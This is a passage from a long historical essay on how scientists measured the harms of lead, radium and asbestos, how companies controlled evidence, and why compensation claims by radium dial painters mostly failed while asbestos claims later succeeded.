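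These invented figures illustrate how weak the evidence from a clean record can be. Someone who initially thought the product was as likely to be harmful as not should lower that estimate only from 50% to 49% after hearing of no evidence of harm. If independent scientists had a 90% chance of finding and publishing any harm, the same lack of evidence would lower the estimate to about 9%. If the seller never allows a suitable study, the rule keeps the product on sale forever, even if it is harmful.

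Kehoe did carry out studies, but they could not detect every kind of harm. He looked for the dose at which a doctor could find signs of poisoning in a physical examination. This method cannot reveal damage that has no visible signs, such as harm to a child's ability to learn. He also assumed that the lead in ordinary people's bodies was natural. If traffic was contaminating everyone, the level he considered normal would rise too, and the public would still appear safe.

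Kehoe can reasonably be defended by the standards of his time. He measured doses in human beings when hardly anyone else did, and the idea that a poison is harmless below some dose was orthodox toxicology. Six medical professors had examined leaded gasoline in 1926 and declined to recommend a ban. There was little public money for medical research before the Second World War, so scientists studying an industrial chemical often had to take the industry's money. *The Polluters* (Howard, 2011), a review of a history of industrial pollution, describes many of the scientists who assisted polluters as well-meaning people who thought they knew best how to manage the problem. Kehoe may well have been one of them. In 1965, when he reviewed a paper by the geochemist Clair Patterson that attacked his theory, he called Patterson "woefully ignorant" but favored publication so that others could refute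 the paper.

Kehoe's contemporaries had already pointed out the flaws, which weakens this defense. Henderson had criticized the design of the animal tests, and Hamilton had asked for independent research. The 1926 committee warned that longer exposure and wider use might reveal harm that its short study had missed. *Dynamic Geochemistry of Tetraethyl Lead Dust during the 20th Century* also quotes an April 1925 speech in which Henderson predicted that lead poisoning would develop so gradually that nearly everyone would be using the fuel before the government noticed. A rule that requires proof of harm before action is particularly unsuitable for a hazard that develops this slowly.

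The defense also becomes harder to sustain over time. Kehoe told a Senate committee in 1966 that his results were definitive and that there was no need to consider alternatives to leaded gasoline. By then a Public Health Service study of three cities had found high levels of lead in the air and in many residents' blood. At the same hearings, Patterson condemned health agencies for working with industry to decide whether the public was in danger.

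### The Simpson letters and the Saranac experiments

In 1935 the editor of *Asbestos*, an American trade magazine, asked Sumner Simpson, president of the manufacturer Raybestos-Manhattan, for permission to publish an article on asbestosis. "Always you have requested that for certain obvious reasons we publish nothing," the editor wrote, according to a 1978 news report that Common Dreams (2024) reposted. The magazine had complied with those requests.

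Simpson discussed the request in a letter of October 1, 1935, to Vandiver Brown, the attorney for Johns Manville. "I think the less said about asbestos, the better off we are," he wrote. People often end the quotation there, but *Five Decades of Deceit*, a law firm's compilation of company documents, has a longer extract, although it wrongly identifies Simpson as the president of Johns Manville. In the rest of the sentence, Simpson cautioned that British trade magazines had published several articles on asbestos dust and asbestosis. He then called the American magazine "very decent" for not reprinting them. Brown agreed that the disease should get as little publicity as possible.

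The longer wording shows that Simpson and Brown were not hiding a discovery of their own. Anyone who read the British journals could have learned about asbestosis, and Britain had regulated asbestos dust since 1931. But the letter is strong evidence that both men knew of the disease and were glad that American readers were hearing little about it. The letter does not mention cancer, so it does not show that they knew about that danger.

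Simpson's letters stayed in a company safe until 1969 and then with his son until 1974, when they passed to lawyers, according to Casebriefs' *Threadgill v. Armstrong World Industries, Inc*. Claims Journal's *Why Big Business Can Count on Courts to Keep its Deadly Secrets* (2019), a Reuters investigation, describes how they became public. Ron Motley, a lawyer for sick workers, was losing cases because juries believed that asbestos companies had only recently learned of the danger. In 1978 he found a list of exhibits from another worker's lawsuit in a public court file in Newark, New Jersey. The list led him to the letters, and he got a court order forcing Raybestos to hand them over. He shared them with other lawyers and a reporter, and within months they featured in congressional hearings.

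The list was in the court's file because federal rules then required the parties to submit their discovery documents. An amendment that took effect in 2000 prohibited this. Judges now also routinely issue protective orders, which stop lawyers from sharing what they find. A lawyer today would probably find no such list and could not share the letters as freely. Defenders of protective orders argue that internal files are private and that unproven allegations can damage a company unfairly.

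Asbestos companies could keep a magazine quiet by asking politely, but they had more formal control over the Saranac Laboratory in upstate New York, which tested asbestos dust on animals. Its director, Le Roy Gardner, was a leading authority on dust diseases. The Asbestos Podcast, produced by a law firm for asbestos victims, describes a 1936 contract in which nine companies agreed to fund the work. Schepers, a physician who visited the laboratory in 1949 and later directed it, writes in *Chronology of Asbestos Cancer Discoveries* (1995) that Gardner did not have the sponsors' permission to publish the results.

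In 1943 Gardner reported to Johns Manville that 81.8% of a group of mice had developed cancer after breathing chrysotile dust. Nine mice out of eleven would give that percentage, so the group may have been very small. Gardner planned a second experiment with a cancer-resistant strain but died before it began. In October 1948, while the sponsors were discussing a draft of the laboratory's report on asbestos, an executive at the asbestos company Keasbey & Mattison wrote to Brown that the report belonged to those who had paid for the experiments. The executive considered the tumor results inconclusive and wanted the paragraph about them deleted. Gardner's successor, Arthur Vorwald, published a shortened version in 1951 that left out the cancers in mice.

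Schepers had come across some of the evidence in 1949, while investigating for South Africa's government whether chrysotile caused cancer. He found slides of the mouse tumors in Gardner's files, along with records of nine lung cancers and two mesotheliomas in Quebec asbestos workers. Two company doctors in Quebec told him they knew of only six lung cancers among about 6,000 current employees, which they did not find alarming. They had never heard of the 11 cases in Gardner's files. The lawyer for the Quebec mining companies had been collecting cases among men who had left their jobs, and had taken the records to Gardner in confidence.

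Schepers told the doctors and the lawyer about the mice. When he got back to Saranac, he writes, the slides had disappeared from the files and Vorwald reprimanded him for talking. Brown asked him to withdraw his report to the South African government and, when he refused, flew to Johannesburg to retrieve it. This is one man's recollection, 45 years later, of events in which he played a leading part. But Gardner's handwritten notes had by then come out in court proceedings, and Schepers used them to support his account of the tumors.

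Researchers still disagree about what the sponsors were trying to do. Lilienfeld (1991) concluded in *The silence* that the asbestos industry and many of its insurers systematically developed evidence on cancer and then suppressed it. The epidemiologist Philip Enterline questioned whether there was any discovery to suppress, because he understood the mouse tumors to be benign. Schepers replied that Gardner's notes described most of them as malignant, and that companies would not have reacted so strongly to benign tumors in mice. Schepers also defended Gardner as incorruptible.

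Some evidence supports a more innocent explanation. According to The Asbestos Podcast's *The Saranac Coverup*, Gardner himself advised leaving cancer out of the report in 1943. The podcast's makers represent victims and have no obvious reason to help the companies' case. A careful scientist might well have wanted to repeat a startling result from a few mice before publishing it, and the laboratory did begin the second experiment in 1951. The mice that breathed chrysotile in that study had 5.7 times the tumor risk of the control group.

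However, that experiment did not start for eight years, and workers heard nothing about the first one during that time. The sponsors could have published the 1943 result with a warning that it was preliminary. Even if every executive sincerely thought the evidence was too weak to publish, the people making that decision stood to lose money from publication.

### Access to workers, samples and publication

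In each industry, the company controlled access to the people at risk, the material scientists needed to test, and the right to publish. It could often prevent a discovery by withholding just one of these. Joseph Knef, a dentist treating a radium painter whose jaw was decaying, asked the company for its paint formula, but it refused. Knef initially suspected phosphorus. At Turner Brothers, three in-house investigations found no sign of lung cancer in asbestos workers, but Gee and Greenberg report that the company doctor admitted his knowledge of statistics was "nil". The company then gave Richard Doll, an independent epidemiologist, access to the same workforce. He found ten times the expected risk of lung cancer among workers with at least 20 years' exposure, and published the result in 1955 although the directors tried to suppress it.

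Companies had the least control over evidence that scientists could get elsewhere. When asbestos companies refused to let the American doctor Irving Selikoff see their records, he used a trade union's lists of insulation workers instead. Evidence about leaded gasoline was even harder to control once independent researchers had the right instruments, because the lead was in the air of every city and they could collect it without Ethyl's permission.

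## How independent measurement turned suspicion into proof

Scientists outside the three industries eventually detected radium in the breath and bones of dial painters, compared the lead in modern people with an estimate of the natural amount, and counted deaths among asbestos workers. Companies could still dispute what the results meant, but it became much harder to deny that there was anything to explain.

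### Radium in breath and bone

Scientists in the 1920s measured radium with an electroscope, a metal case containing an insulated metal strip with a thin gold leaf attached. Charging the strip makes it repel the leaf, which swings outward. Radiation makes the air in the case conduct electricity, so the charge leaks away and the leaf drifts back. An observer times the drift through a microscope, subtracts the slow drift that occurs with no radium nearby, and compares the result with the drift from a known quantity of radium. If one microgram moves the leaf two scale divisions a minute and a sample moves it six, the sample contains three micrograms.

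An electroscope can detect radium in a living person from gamma rays leaving the body or radon in the breath. The gamma rays come from some of the atoms that radium decays into. Radon is a radioactive gas that radium produces, and the blood carries it to the lungs. After death, a pathologist can burn bone to ash and measure the radium in it.

Harrison Martland, the chief medical examiner of Essex County, New Jersey, used all three methods in 1925. Coursey records that he tested Grace Fryer's breath early that year and told her in July that her body contained radioactive substances. Sabin von Sochocky, whom the radium company had replaced as president in 1921, helped Martland autopsy the chemist Edwin Leman in June and suggested examining dial painters next. The two men placed an electroscope 18 inches above the chest of Sarah Maillefer, a painter who was already gravely ill, and sampled her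 breath. She died on June 18, and Martland found radium in her bones, liver and spleen. He also found that von Sochocky was radioactive.

Many doctors considered radium a medicine. The American Medical Association approved radium solutions for internal use in 1914 and did not withdraw its approval until 1932. When Martland presented his findings in October 1925, Frederick Flinn, the company's consultant, reasonably asked why patients injected with radium had not developed the painters' bone disease. Martland answered, probably wrongly, that specks of paint left in the mouth stimulated bacteria there, and that the radium in the bone had nothing to do with the disease. But his readings did not depend on this explanation, and other people could repeat them.

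Flinn changed his mind because of a measurement. According to *Radium in Humans* (Rowland, 1994), a review of American research on people exposed to radium, he concluded in 1926 that dial painting was not hazardous. He then examined a painter from a Connecticut clock factory whose thigh bone had broken when she tripped, though she did not fall. Her body contained about 100 micrograms of radium. In 1928 he wrote that radioactive material was "at the bottom of the trouble".

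The largest amount of radium measured in the New Jersey lawsuit was in the body of Amelia "Mollie" Maggia, who had painted dials at the Orange plant until her death in 1922, before anyone suspected radium. Two of her sisters were among the five women suing the company, and their lawyer, Raymond Berry, persuaded the family to allow an exhumation in October 1927. The chemist Alexander Gettler and his colleagues wrapped photographic film around her bones, and the radiation left images on it. They then measured eight pieces of bone and four soft organs, and calculated that her body held 48.4 micrograms of radium, 99% of it in the skeleton. Coursey points out that the decimal place is not meaningful, because they had extrapolated from about 22% of the body's weight. But even a large error would have left far too much radium to explain away.

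### Elizabeth Hughes and the tests of 1928

For the five living women, Berry relied on Elizabeth Hughes, a physicist who had calibrated radium at the US Bureau of Standards and had worked for the radium company from 1920 to 1922. In November 1927 she had each woman breathe for about five minutes through a row of bottles leading to an electroscope. Calcium chloride and sulfuric acid in the bottles dried the breath, because moisture can also discharge an electroscope, and glass wool caught any dust that could have carried radium from somewhere else. For all five women, the electroscope's leaf fell at least twice as fast as normal, a rate Hughes had established by testing people who had not worked with radium.

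The company's lawyer, Edward Markley, cross-examined Hughes in April 1928. He had her admit that she was a housewife with small children, had not worked in a laboratory for five years and had never given this test before. When he pressed her to say how much radium she had found, she answered that the test was qualitative, meaning it could detect radioactivity but not measure it. She eventually offered "thousandth of a millimicrogram", which let Markley suggest that the amount was trivial. The exchange was misleading because a trace of radon in a few minutes' breath can come from a dangerous quantity of radium in the bones.

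The company had run its own test on the Sunday before the hearing. Flinn, the chemist Herman Schlundt and Howard Barker, a company vice president, examined the five women with an electroscope and reported no radium. Flinn had held the instrument two to three feet away, with a table shielding part of each woman's body. The reading from a small source falls with the square of the distance, so at three feet it would be about a quarter of the reading at Martland's 18 inches. The test could easily have missed radium. Coursey believes that Flinn understood the effect of distance and held the instrument that far away to get a negative result.

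The court also allowed Gettler and Hughes to test the women with an electroscope, and they found that at least one was radioactive. Hughes then tested the women's breath using screens of pure zinc sulfide, the material that glows in radium paint. She first checked in a darkroom that the screens gave off no light. When each of the five women breathed on a screen, Hughes saw tiny flashes through a microscope as alpha particles struck it.

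Hughes was independent of the company but not of the lawsuit, since Berry employed her from 1928 to 1930, and in a later case she received $800, a tenth of the settlement. Confirmation from the company's side was therefore valuable. In November 1928, five months after the women had settled, Barker and Schlundt tested them again, this time with Gioacchino Failla, a medical physicist at New York's Memorial Hospital. Failla declared all five women radioactive.

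### From individual cases to a limit

The illnesses of a few women could show that radium was dangerous, but not how much a worker could safely carry in the body. Under pressure from Alice Hamilton and the public, the US Public Health Service held a conference in December 1928 and then surveyed the industry. Its physicists examined hundreds of radium workers and unexposed people between June 1929 and March 1930. Failla calibrated the gamma-ray test by placing known amounts of radon in a corpse, to account for the radiation that a body absorbs.

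The survey divided the workers by whether they had started before or after January 1, 1927, roughly when painters stopped pointing brushes with their lips. The most radium measured in any worker's body was 11.3 micrograms in the earlier group and 3.5 in the later one. No reading in the comparison group exceeded 0.8, and a typical error was about 0.3. The 3.5 reading was therefore too high to be measurement error, and it showed that a worker could still take in a substantial amount of radium without putting a brush in her mouth.

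The readings for individuals were rougher than those error figures suggest. Coursey reproduces results for seven workers whom the physicists tested by both gamma rays and breath. The averages were fairly close, at 4.1 micrograms by gamma rays and 3.2 by breath, but one worker measured 2.8 by gamma rays and 0.2 by breath. One reason for such gaps is that people breathe out only part of the radon their bodies produce, and the share varies widely. The Public Health Service did not publish the survey until 1933.

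Robley Evans, a physicist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, made more accurate measurements. He measured exhaled radon and, with a more sensitive detector, the gamma rays from radon that decayed inside the body. By 1940 there were reliable figures for 27 people. As war approached, the armed forces wanted large numbers of glowing dials, and a committee of nine, including Evans, Martland, Failla and Flinn, met to write safety rules for the Bureau of Standards.

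Rowland writes that the committee had evidence from 27 people. Seven carried 0.5 micrograms of radium or less and had no symptoms. The other 20 carried between 1.2 and 23 micrograms, and all of them had symptoms. The committee set the limit at 0.1 micrograms, a fifth of the highest burden without symptoms and a twelfth of the lowest burden with them. That exact number did not follow from the data. Coursey reports that the members chose a level they would be comfortable with if their own wives and daughters were the workers, but left this reason out of the published handbook.

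The limit had a further margin of safety because most of the 27 had taken in their radium decades earlier and had since lost nearly all of it. A formula that researchers later fitted to patients injected with radium shows how large this margin was:

share of radium remaining after t days = 0.54 × t^(−0.52)

About 2.5% of absorbed radium remains in the body after one year and 0.5% after 20 years. Someone with 0.5 micrograms after 20 years would have had about 2.4 micrograms one year after the exposure, yet the committee said a worker should never have more than 0.1 micrograms.

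Twenty-seven people is a small sample, and a person without symptoms in 1940 could still have developed cancer later. Later evidence has nonetheless supported the limit. Researchers eventually measured about 2,400 people, and bone cancer appeared to be very rare among women who had absorbed less than 100 micrograms, which would leave about 0.5 micrograms in the body after 20 years. Rowland found no radium-induced cancer in anyone who started dial painting after 1925, although this was probably due more to the end of lip-pointing than to the limit.

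Measurement could also rule out swallowed radium as the cause of a death. In 1969 researchers exhumed one of the 18 workers whose deaths Martland had attributed to radium poisoning and found almost no radium in the body. Rowland suggests that gamma rays from radium stored in the plant may have caused that worker's anemia instead. The anemia would still have been a work injury, but a limit on swallowed radium would not have prevented it.

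### How much lead is natural?

Measuring lead in people was easy by comparison, and Robert Kehoe had been doing it since the 1920s, but it was hard to know what to compare the results with. Needleman and Gee describe how Kehoe first compared men who handled the gasoline additive with other men at the same plant in Dayton, Ohio. He found lead in both groups and took this as a sign that some lead in the body was normal. After critics objected that the whole plant was contaminated, he tested farmers in a remote village outside Mexico City. They had lead in their bodies too, but their food and utensils also contained lead, so they were not an uncontaminated comparison group either.

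Clair Patterson, a geochemist at the California Institute of Technology (Caltech), had calculated the age of the Earth, about 4.5 billion years, from minute traces of lead in minerals. Lead from the air, the laboratory and his own chemicals kept contaminating his samples, so he developed elaborate methods to keep it out. He concluded that the contamination was itself worth studying.

Everyone carried some industrial lead, so in 1965 Patterson estimated how much lead a person would contain without it. Plants absorb some metals more readily than others, and so do the animals that eat them. He used the known behavior of calcium, strontium and barium to estimate how strongly this process would filter out lead. In his later essay *Lead Pollution*, he wrote that soil contains about 2,000 times as much calcium as lead, while an uncontaminated mammal would probably contain 500,000 times as much.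 An adult has roughly a kilogram of calcium, which implies about two milligrams of natural lead, but the average American had several hundred. Patterson checked the estimate against the amounts of chemically similar metals in the body.

Caltech's *Lead*, a magazine article from October 1965, compares his estimates of the lead a person absorbed each day:

| Source | Natural conditions (micrograms) | United States, 1965 (micrograms) |
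|---|---|---|
| Food | 1 | 20 |
| Water | 0.05 | 1 |
| Air | 0.004 | 10 in cities, 1 in the country |
| Tobacco, 1½ packs a day | none | 10 |

Patterson estimated that the body absorbs only about 5% of the lead it swallows but about 40% of the lead it breathes in. At those rates, a nonsmoker in a city absorbed about 30 times the natural amount of lead, a third of it from the air, which Kehoe had treated as a minor source.

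He and his colleagues also traced the lead's source. Lead atoms come in several weights, called isotopes, whose proportions differ from one ore deposit to another. Lead in Los Angeles air, San Diego gasoline and snow on a remote Californian mountain had the same proportions, which differed from those of lead that had settled on the nearby ocean floor in prehistoric times. Greenland ice later provided a direct record of lead levels over time. By Patterson's account, lead in the snow was already 25 times the natural level at the start of the Industrial Revolution and 150 times by about 1940, then tripled in two decades.

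Patterson's evidence about health was weaker. The average American had 0.25 parts per million of lead in the blood, compared with an estimated natural level below 0.01 and about 0.8 in people with obvious lead poisoning. Patterson argued that harm must increase gradually between those points, and that the average American therefore suffered from "severe chronic lead insult". This was plausible, since the average level was already about a third of the level in people with obvious poisoning. But he had measured only exposure, so a critic could accept all his chemistry and still doubt that people with average levels were ill.

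Patterson later recalled that representatives of the Ethyl Corporation visited him and tried to "buy me out through research support". After he refused, the Public Health Service did not renew a long-standing contract with him, and the American Petroleum Institute ended another. Needleman and Gee write that members of Caltech's board of trustees asked the head of his department to fire him. The timing suggests retaliation but does not prove that Ethyl arranged any of this. Patterson continued his research and was eventually elected to the National Academy of Sciences. Later work estimated that modern people carried about 600 times the preindustrial level of lead, so his 1965 estimate of 100 times was, if anything, too low.

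### Lead in children's teeth

The pediatrician Herbert Needleman found evidence of harm by measuring the lead in children's teeth. Blood tests mainly show recent exposure, so they can miss high exposure from years earlier. Teeth store lead for years, and children shed their milk teeth naturally. Needleman collected teeth from more than 2,000 children and compared the lead in them with the children's intelligence and behavior. He published the results in 1979. The IQ comparison covered 58 children with high lead and 100 with low. The high-lead group had IQs about five points lower, although none of them had been treated for lead poisoning.

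The lead industry called a loss of five IQ points insignificant. That is arguable for one child, since a person's score can vary by that much from one test to the next. But across a whole population, a five-point drop in the average makes a large difference at the extremes. If IQ has an average of 100 and a standard deviation of 15, about 2.3% of children score below 70 and the same share score above 130. If every score fell by five points, 4.8% would score below 70 and 1% above 130.

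A correlation like this does not prove that lead was responsible. Children who live in old, run-down housing swallow more lead from paint, and they may also have poorer schools and less medical care. Critics focused on how Needleman had handled such differences and chosen the children. Needleman and Gee say that industry eventually resorted to "character assassination", although Needleman is not a neutral witness. A hearing board at his university, the University of Pittsburgh, cleared him of scientific misconduct in 1992.

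The strongest support for his result came from other studies. As leaded gasoline disappeared, researchers could for the first time compare exposed children with children who had very little lead in their blood, one microgram per deciliter or less. They found lower IQs even in exposed children with less than 10 micrograms per deciliter. The limit for children based on Kehoe's work had been six times higher. Kehoe could not have made this comparison because practically every child in his day had too much lead to serve as a control.

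### Counting deaths among insulation workers

Most early reports of lung cancer in asbestos workers came from autopsies. Skeptics replied that hospitals were more likely to perform autopsies on unusual cases, which would exaggerate the link, and that many reports left out whether the patients smoked. To answer them, researchers had to start with a complete list of workers and trace what happened to each one.

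For *Asbestos Exposure and Neoplasia* (1964), Selikoff, Churg and Hammond got such a list from the insulation workers' union in New York and Newark. It was unusually suitable because insulators seldom left the trade, the union kept good employment records, and its welfare fund recorded when and where members died. Selikoff's team identified all 632 men who were members at the end of 1942 and followed them for 20 years, including those who retired or changed jobs. The company doctors in Quebec had left such men out of their count.

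The team then calculated how many deaths to expect if asbestos had no effect. They counted only the years starting 20 years after a man's first exposure, because earlier studies suggested that the cancers seldom appeared sooner. They added up those years for each age group and multiplied the total by the death rate of white American men of the same age at the same time. For example, the men lived a combined 255 of those years between the ages of 60 and 64 during 1958–1962. The national death rate for that group was 272 per 10,000 a year, so the team expected about seven deaths, including 0.4 from lung cancer.

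| Period | All deaths | Expected | Deaths from cancer of the lung or its lining | Expected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1943–1947 | 28 | 39.7 | 6 | 0.8 |
| 1948–1952 | 54 | 50.8 | 8 | 1.4 |
| 1953–1957 | 85 | 56.6 | 13 | 2.0 |
| 1958–1962 | 88 | 56.4 | 18 | 2.4 |
| Total | 255 | 203.5 | 45 | 6.6 |

(The paper prints 54.4 expected deaths for the last period, but its own death rates give 56.4, which also agrees with its total.)

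In the first five years, the insulators died less often than other men. This is normal in a study of workers, because seriously ill people are usually not employed. A company that had stopped counting in 1947 could have reported that asbestos workers were healthier than average. But six had already died of cancer of the lung or its lining, when fewer than one such death was expected.

Over the full 20 years, the men died of these cancers at 6.8 times the expected rate. Another 12 died of asbestosis. Four died of mesothelioma, which is so rare that a single case would have been surprising. Deaths from cancer of the stomach, colon and rectum were also about three times the expected number, but all other cancers caused 21 deaths, against an expected 20.5. If careless record-keeping had produced the excess, it would probably have raised the number of deaths from other cancers too.

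Smoking was the most serious alternative explanation for the insulators' lung cancers. Selikoff and colleagues did not know how much the dead men had smoked, and the survivors they interviewed were somewhat more likely to have smoked than other men. The researchers therefore considered the worst case, in which every insulator had smoked at least a pack a day. The group's lung cancer rate would then have been about 3.4 times the national rate, only half the rate they found, so smoking alone could not explain the excess.

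The insulators' exposure was fairly light, because they worked with asbestos intermittently and their materials often contained only 2% to 20% of it. This made the results alarming for the electricians, plumbers and carpenters who breathed the same dust on the same sites. A study of 632 men was too small to show much about a cancer as rare as mesothelioma, but the union had members across the United States and Canada. *Asbestos Disease Among Insulation Workers* (Selikoff, 1980) reported that, of about 17,800 members, 175 had died of mesothelioma.

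### Instruments, access and money

Each of these studies needed suitable tools, but not always new ones. Martland and Hughes used electroscopes, which the radium industry already used to check its product, and the radium from Martland's first two autopsies was measured with one in the company's own laboratory. Patterson used methods designed for dating rocks. Selikoff's team needed little more than death certificates and national statistics, which any asbestos company could have used decades earlier.

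The researchers also had to reach exposed people without going through an employer. Martland could examine the dead because he was the county's medical examiner, and Berry's clients agreed to Hughes's tests. Needleman could collect baby teeth that children had shed. Selikoff had the help of a union that wanted to know whether asbestos was harming its members.

Finally, the research needed funding from outside the industry. The City of New York funded Selikoff's study. The Public Health Service and the Atomic Energy Commission supported Patterson's early work on lead pollution, so losing the petroleum industry's money did not end his research. Needleman used federal funds that became available after 1970, when the government began funding substantial research on lead and children for the first time since 1925. Patterson's lost contract suggests that public funding was also subject to pressure,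 but a scientist with several funders could keep working after losing one.

A valid comparison also mattered. Hughes tested the breath of people who had never worked with radium, and Selikoff's team had national death rates. Kehoe had no equivalent, because lead had reached the whole population before anyone had measured an unexposed person.

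## How compensation claims failed for radium and succeeded for asbestos

By 1928 scientists could show that a dial painter had radium in her body, but to win compensation she also needed a law that covered her disease, a lawyer willing to take the case and a filing deadline that had not passed. *The New Jersey Radium Dial Workers and the Dynamics of Occupational Disease* (DeVille and Steiner, 1997) reports that over 800 women painted dials at the Orange factory between 1917 and 1923, and that fewer than a dozen received any money for their injuries. Asbestos workers faced many of the same obstacles until the 1970s, when American courts removed several of them.

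### Why so few dial painters sued

New Jersey's workers' compensation law of 1911 left out occupational diseases. In 1924 the legislature added nine of them, including anthrax and lead poisoning, but not radium poisoning, which doctors were only beginning to suspect. It added "radium necrosis" (the death of bone tissue from radium) in 1926 because of the publicity about the dial painters, but the change did not apply to past cases. Harrison Martland pointed out that radium would kill many workers without causing necrosis in their jaws. Even workers with a listed disease had to file within a year of their last exposure, while most other states counted the time from when the disease appeared. In *Occupational-Disease Legislation in the United States, 1936*, the Bureau of Labor Statistics counted 46 states with workers' compensation laws, of which only 16 covered occupational diseases.

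A woman outside the compensation scheme could sue the company, but only within two years of the injury. New Jersey's highest court had ruled in 1920 that this deadline applied even if the defendant had fraudulently hidden its wrongdoing. The only way around it was through the Court of Chancery, a separate court that could stop a company from using the deadline as a defense if its dishonesty had caused the delay. U.S. Radium's lawyers noted in a memorandum that nearly all the plaintiffs had left the company about ten years before suing.

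Personal-injury lawyers usually worked for a share of the winnings, so they avoided cases they expected to lose. Several told Grace Fryer and her former colleagues that they were too late, and others wanted payment in advance. One lawyer settled three cases in 1926 and then took no more. The case of the only worker still alive settled for $9,000, and the other two settled for $3,000 and $1,000, which suggests that delay could save the company money.

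The women also had trouble showing that the factory was to blame. Arthur Roeder, the company's president, said in June 1925 that fifty other factories did similar work without any such illness. Even Fryer's lawyer, Raymond Berry, conceded in 1927 that this counted against his clients.

DeVille and Steiner explain why the other factories looked safe. The Orange paint contained mostly mesothorium, a form of radium with a half-life of about six years. Nearly half of it decays within five years, compared with about 0.2% of ordinary radium, so the Orange women received much more of their radiation early. They also painted cheap paper dials with water-based paint and soft brushes that needed constant pointing. Many other factories used a bitter-tasting, oil-based paint that workers could apply with a metal stylus. Dial painters elsewhere also fell ill, but later, and some had settled quietly. Frederick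 Flinn, the company's consultant, told a doctor that he had settled cases in Connecticut out of court and could have done the same in New Jersey.

Suing could also expose a claimant to criticism and surveillance. Ethel Metz, who brought a claim in 1929, said her neighbors criticized her because she looked well. Detectives working for the company's lawyers reported on her boyfriends, her parties and her pregnancy before marriage. None of this was relevant to whether radium had injured her, but the threat of making it public could have given the company leverage in a settlement.

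### The settlement of June 1928

Berry sued U.S. Radium in May 1927 on behalf of Fryer, Katherine Schaub, Edna Hussman and the sisters Quinta McDonald and Albina Larice. Each woman claimed $250,000, according to HistoryNet. Berry argued that the company had failed to provide a safe workplace and should be strictly liable because radium paint was so hazardous. The company answered that the women had sued too late, so Berry took the case to the Court of Chancery.

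The hearing began in January 1928 and resumed in April. The company's lawyers then said an important witness had to leave town, and the next free date was in September. Some of the women weighed as little as 70 pounds, and doctors had given them about a year to live. Newspapers were outraged. In June, days before a trial, the company settled without admitting liability.

Each woman received $10,000 plus $600 a year. The company also paid $15,000 to Berry's legal team, $4,500 in legal costs and up to $7,500 for past medical bills. The initial payments came to at most $77,000, about 6% of what the women had claimed. McDonald died in 1929, Fryer and Schaub in 1933, Hussman in 1939 and Larice in 1946. If the company paid each of them until her death, the annual payments added roughly $24,000. Excluding later medical care, the total would then be at most about $101,000, roughly the price of a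 gram of radium when the women worked for the company.

Coursey notes that William Clark, the federal judge who mediated the settlement, had some financial interest in the company, as Berry later pointed out. But Berry had his own reasons to accept the settlement. He thought he would eventually win the dispute over the deadline, though only after at least two more years of appeals, and his clients did not expect to live that long.

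The settlement also meant that no court ruled on whether the deadline applied. A private settlement does not bind later courts, although HistoryNet credits the five women with setting a precedent for workers' right to sue. Berry saw at the time that the company was paying cash to "work itself into a better position in the future".

In 1930 the company also made Berry agree to take no more radium cases, as a condition of settling the claim of another dial painter, Mae Canfield. He had spent years learning the science and law of radium poisoning, and other lawyers were writing to him for advice. Berry accepted because Canfield was poor and pregnant, and because an important witness had died. American rules of legal ethics now forbid lawyers to make such agreements because they help one client but harm future ones.

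DeVille and Steiner see this as an example of the advantage that "repeat players" have in court, an idea from the legal scholar Marc Galanter. A company that expects many similar lawsuits can settle the cases it might lose and fight the ones it will probably win, so that the resulting precedents favor it. A dying plaintiff has only one case and can't afford to turn down a reasonable offer for the sake of the next plaintiff.

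### Irene La Porte and the missed deadline

The case U.S. Radium chose to fight concerned Irene La Porte, who had painted dials in 1917 and 1918 and for a few weeks in 1920. She was healthy until 1927. Martland diagnosed radium poisoning in October 1930, and she died in June 1931. Her husband sued in May 1932.

In *La Porte v. United States Radium Corporation* (1935), Judge Forman of the federal District Court in New Jersey calculated that Irene La Porte's time to sue had run out in 1922, at least two years before anyone discovered the disease and more than seven years before her own diagnosis. To escape the deadline, her husband had to show that the company had behaved fraudulently or unconscionably during the period for suing, so the case depended on what the company had known by 1922.

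Forman accepted that researchers had suggested by 1913 that radium could settle in the bones, and that articles on occupational injuries from radioactive substances had appeared in 1914 and 1916. But those articles mainly described burns, and other doctors were recommending radium as a medicine. Nobody had studied dial painters. Forman concluded that the company could not have concealed a hazard that "so far as it or the world knew, did not exist". The company's methods had not looked dangerous in 1920, although in 1935 they would "not be merely negligent but criminal".

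This was a defensible reading of the evidence before the court, but that evidence may have been incomplete. Sabin von Sochocky, the company's founder, had reportedly told Berry's side that he had known the women were being injured while they still worked at the plant, and that others in the company had blocked his attempts to protect them. This would have been directly relevant to the question Forman had to decide. But von Sochocky died of radium poisoning in 1928, and his account survives only secondhand, in one of Berry's letters.

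Forman also praised the company for starting investigations and cooperating with them from 1924. But the company suppressed Cecil Drinker's report and then misrepresented it to the state, which is hard to reconcile with that praise. The deception could not have changed the result, however, because it began two years after the deadline.

The opinion also shows how hard it was to sue at the right time. La Porte had suspected radium poisoning in 1927, but her dentist and doctor reassured her. Forman suggested that she might have waited too long to sue, because X-rays from 1925 already showed the damage. He also reasoned, in the company's favor, that if her own doctors could not recognize the disease in 1927, her employer could hardly have predicted it in 1917.

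Forman wrote that only "forward looking, intelligent legislation" could deal with such cases. DeVille and Steiner found no later lawsuits or settlements over work at the Orange plant.

### Catherine Donohue's award

In Illinois, dial painters won their case but had trouble collecting the money. The Radium Dial Company in Ottawa dismissed one of them, Catherine Donohue, in 1931 because, she said, her limp was causing talk. An earlier claim by the Ottawa women had failed, but Illinois then strengthened its law on occupational disease. Leonard Grossman, a Chicago lawyer, represented the women for free. Donohue collapsed at a hearing in February 1938 when she learned that her illness was fatal, and the hearing continued at her home.

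The state's Industrial Commission confirmed Donohue's award that July. She was owed $5,661 at the time of the hearing, and WNIJ, a public radio station, also mentions a pension of $277 a year and a further $730. Radium Dial again tried to use the disease's latency against her. It sought court review, arguing that the commission had no authority because she had left her job in 1931 and become disabled only in 1934.

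The argument failed because employers had to post a bond to obtain a review, guaranteeing that they would pay if they lost, and Radium Dial said it could not provide the $10,000 bond required in its case. In *People ex rel. Radium Dial*, the Illinois Supreme Court refused to excuse the company from this requirement. The law already required employers to show that they could pay compensation or to insure against it, and the court presumed that Radium Dial had done so.

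There was little money to collect. According to Illinois Issues' *The Radium Girls*, Radium Dial had moved its business to New York, beyond the commission's reach, and the Ottawa women had only $10,000 to share. Donohue's award alone would have taken more than half of it, and some women got nothing. Yet Joseph Kelly, the company's former president, had opened another dial-painting firm, Luminous Processes, a few blocks from Radium Dial's old Ottawa plant and hired many of the same workers. That firm stayed in business into the 1970s.

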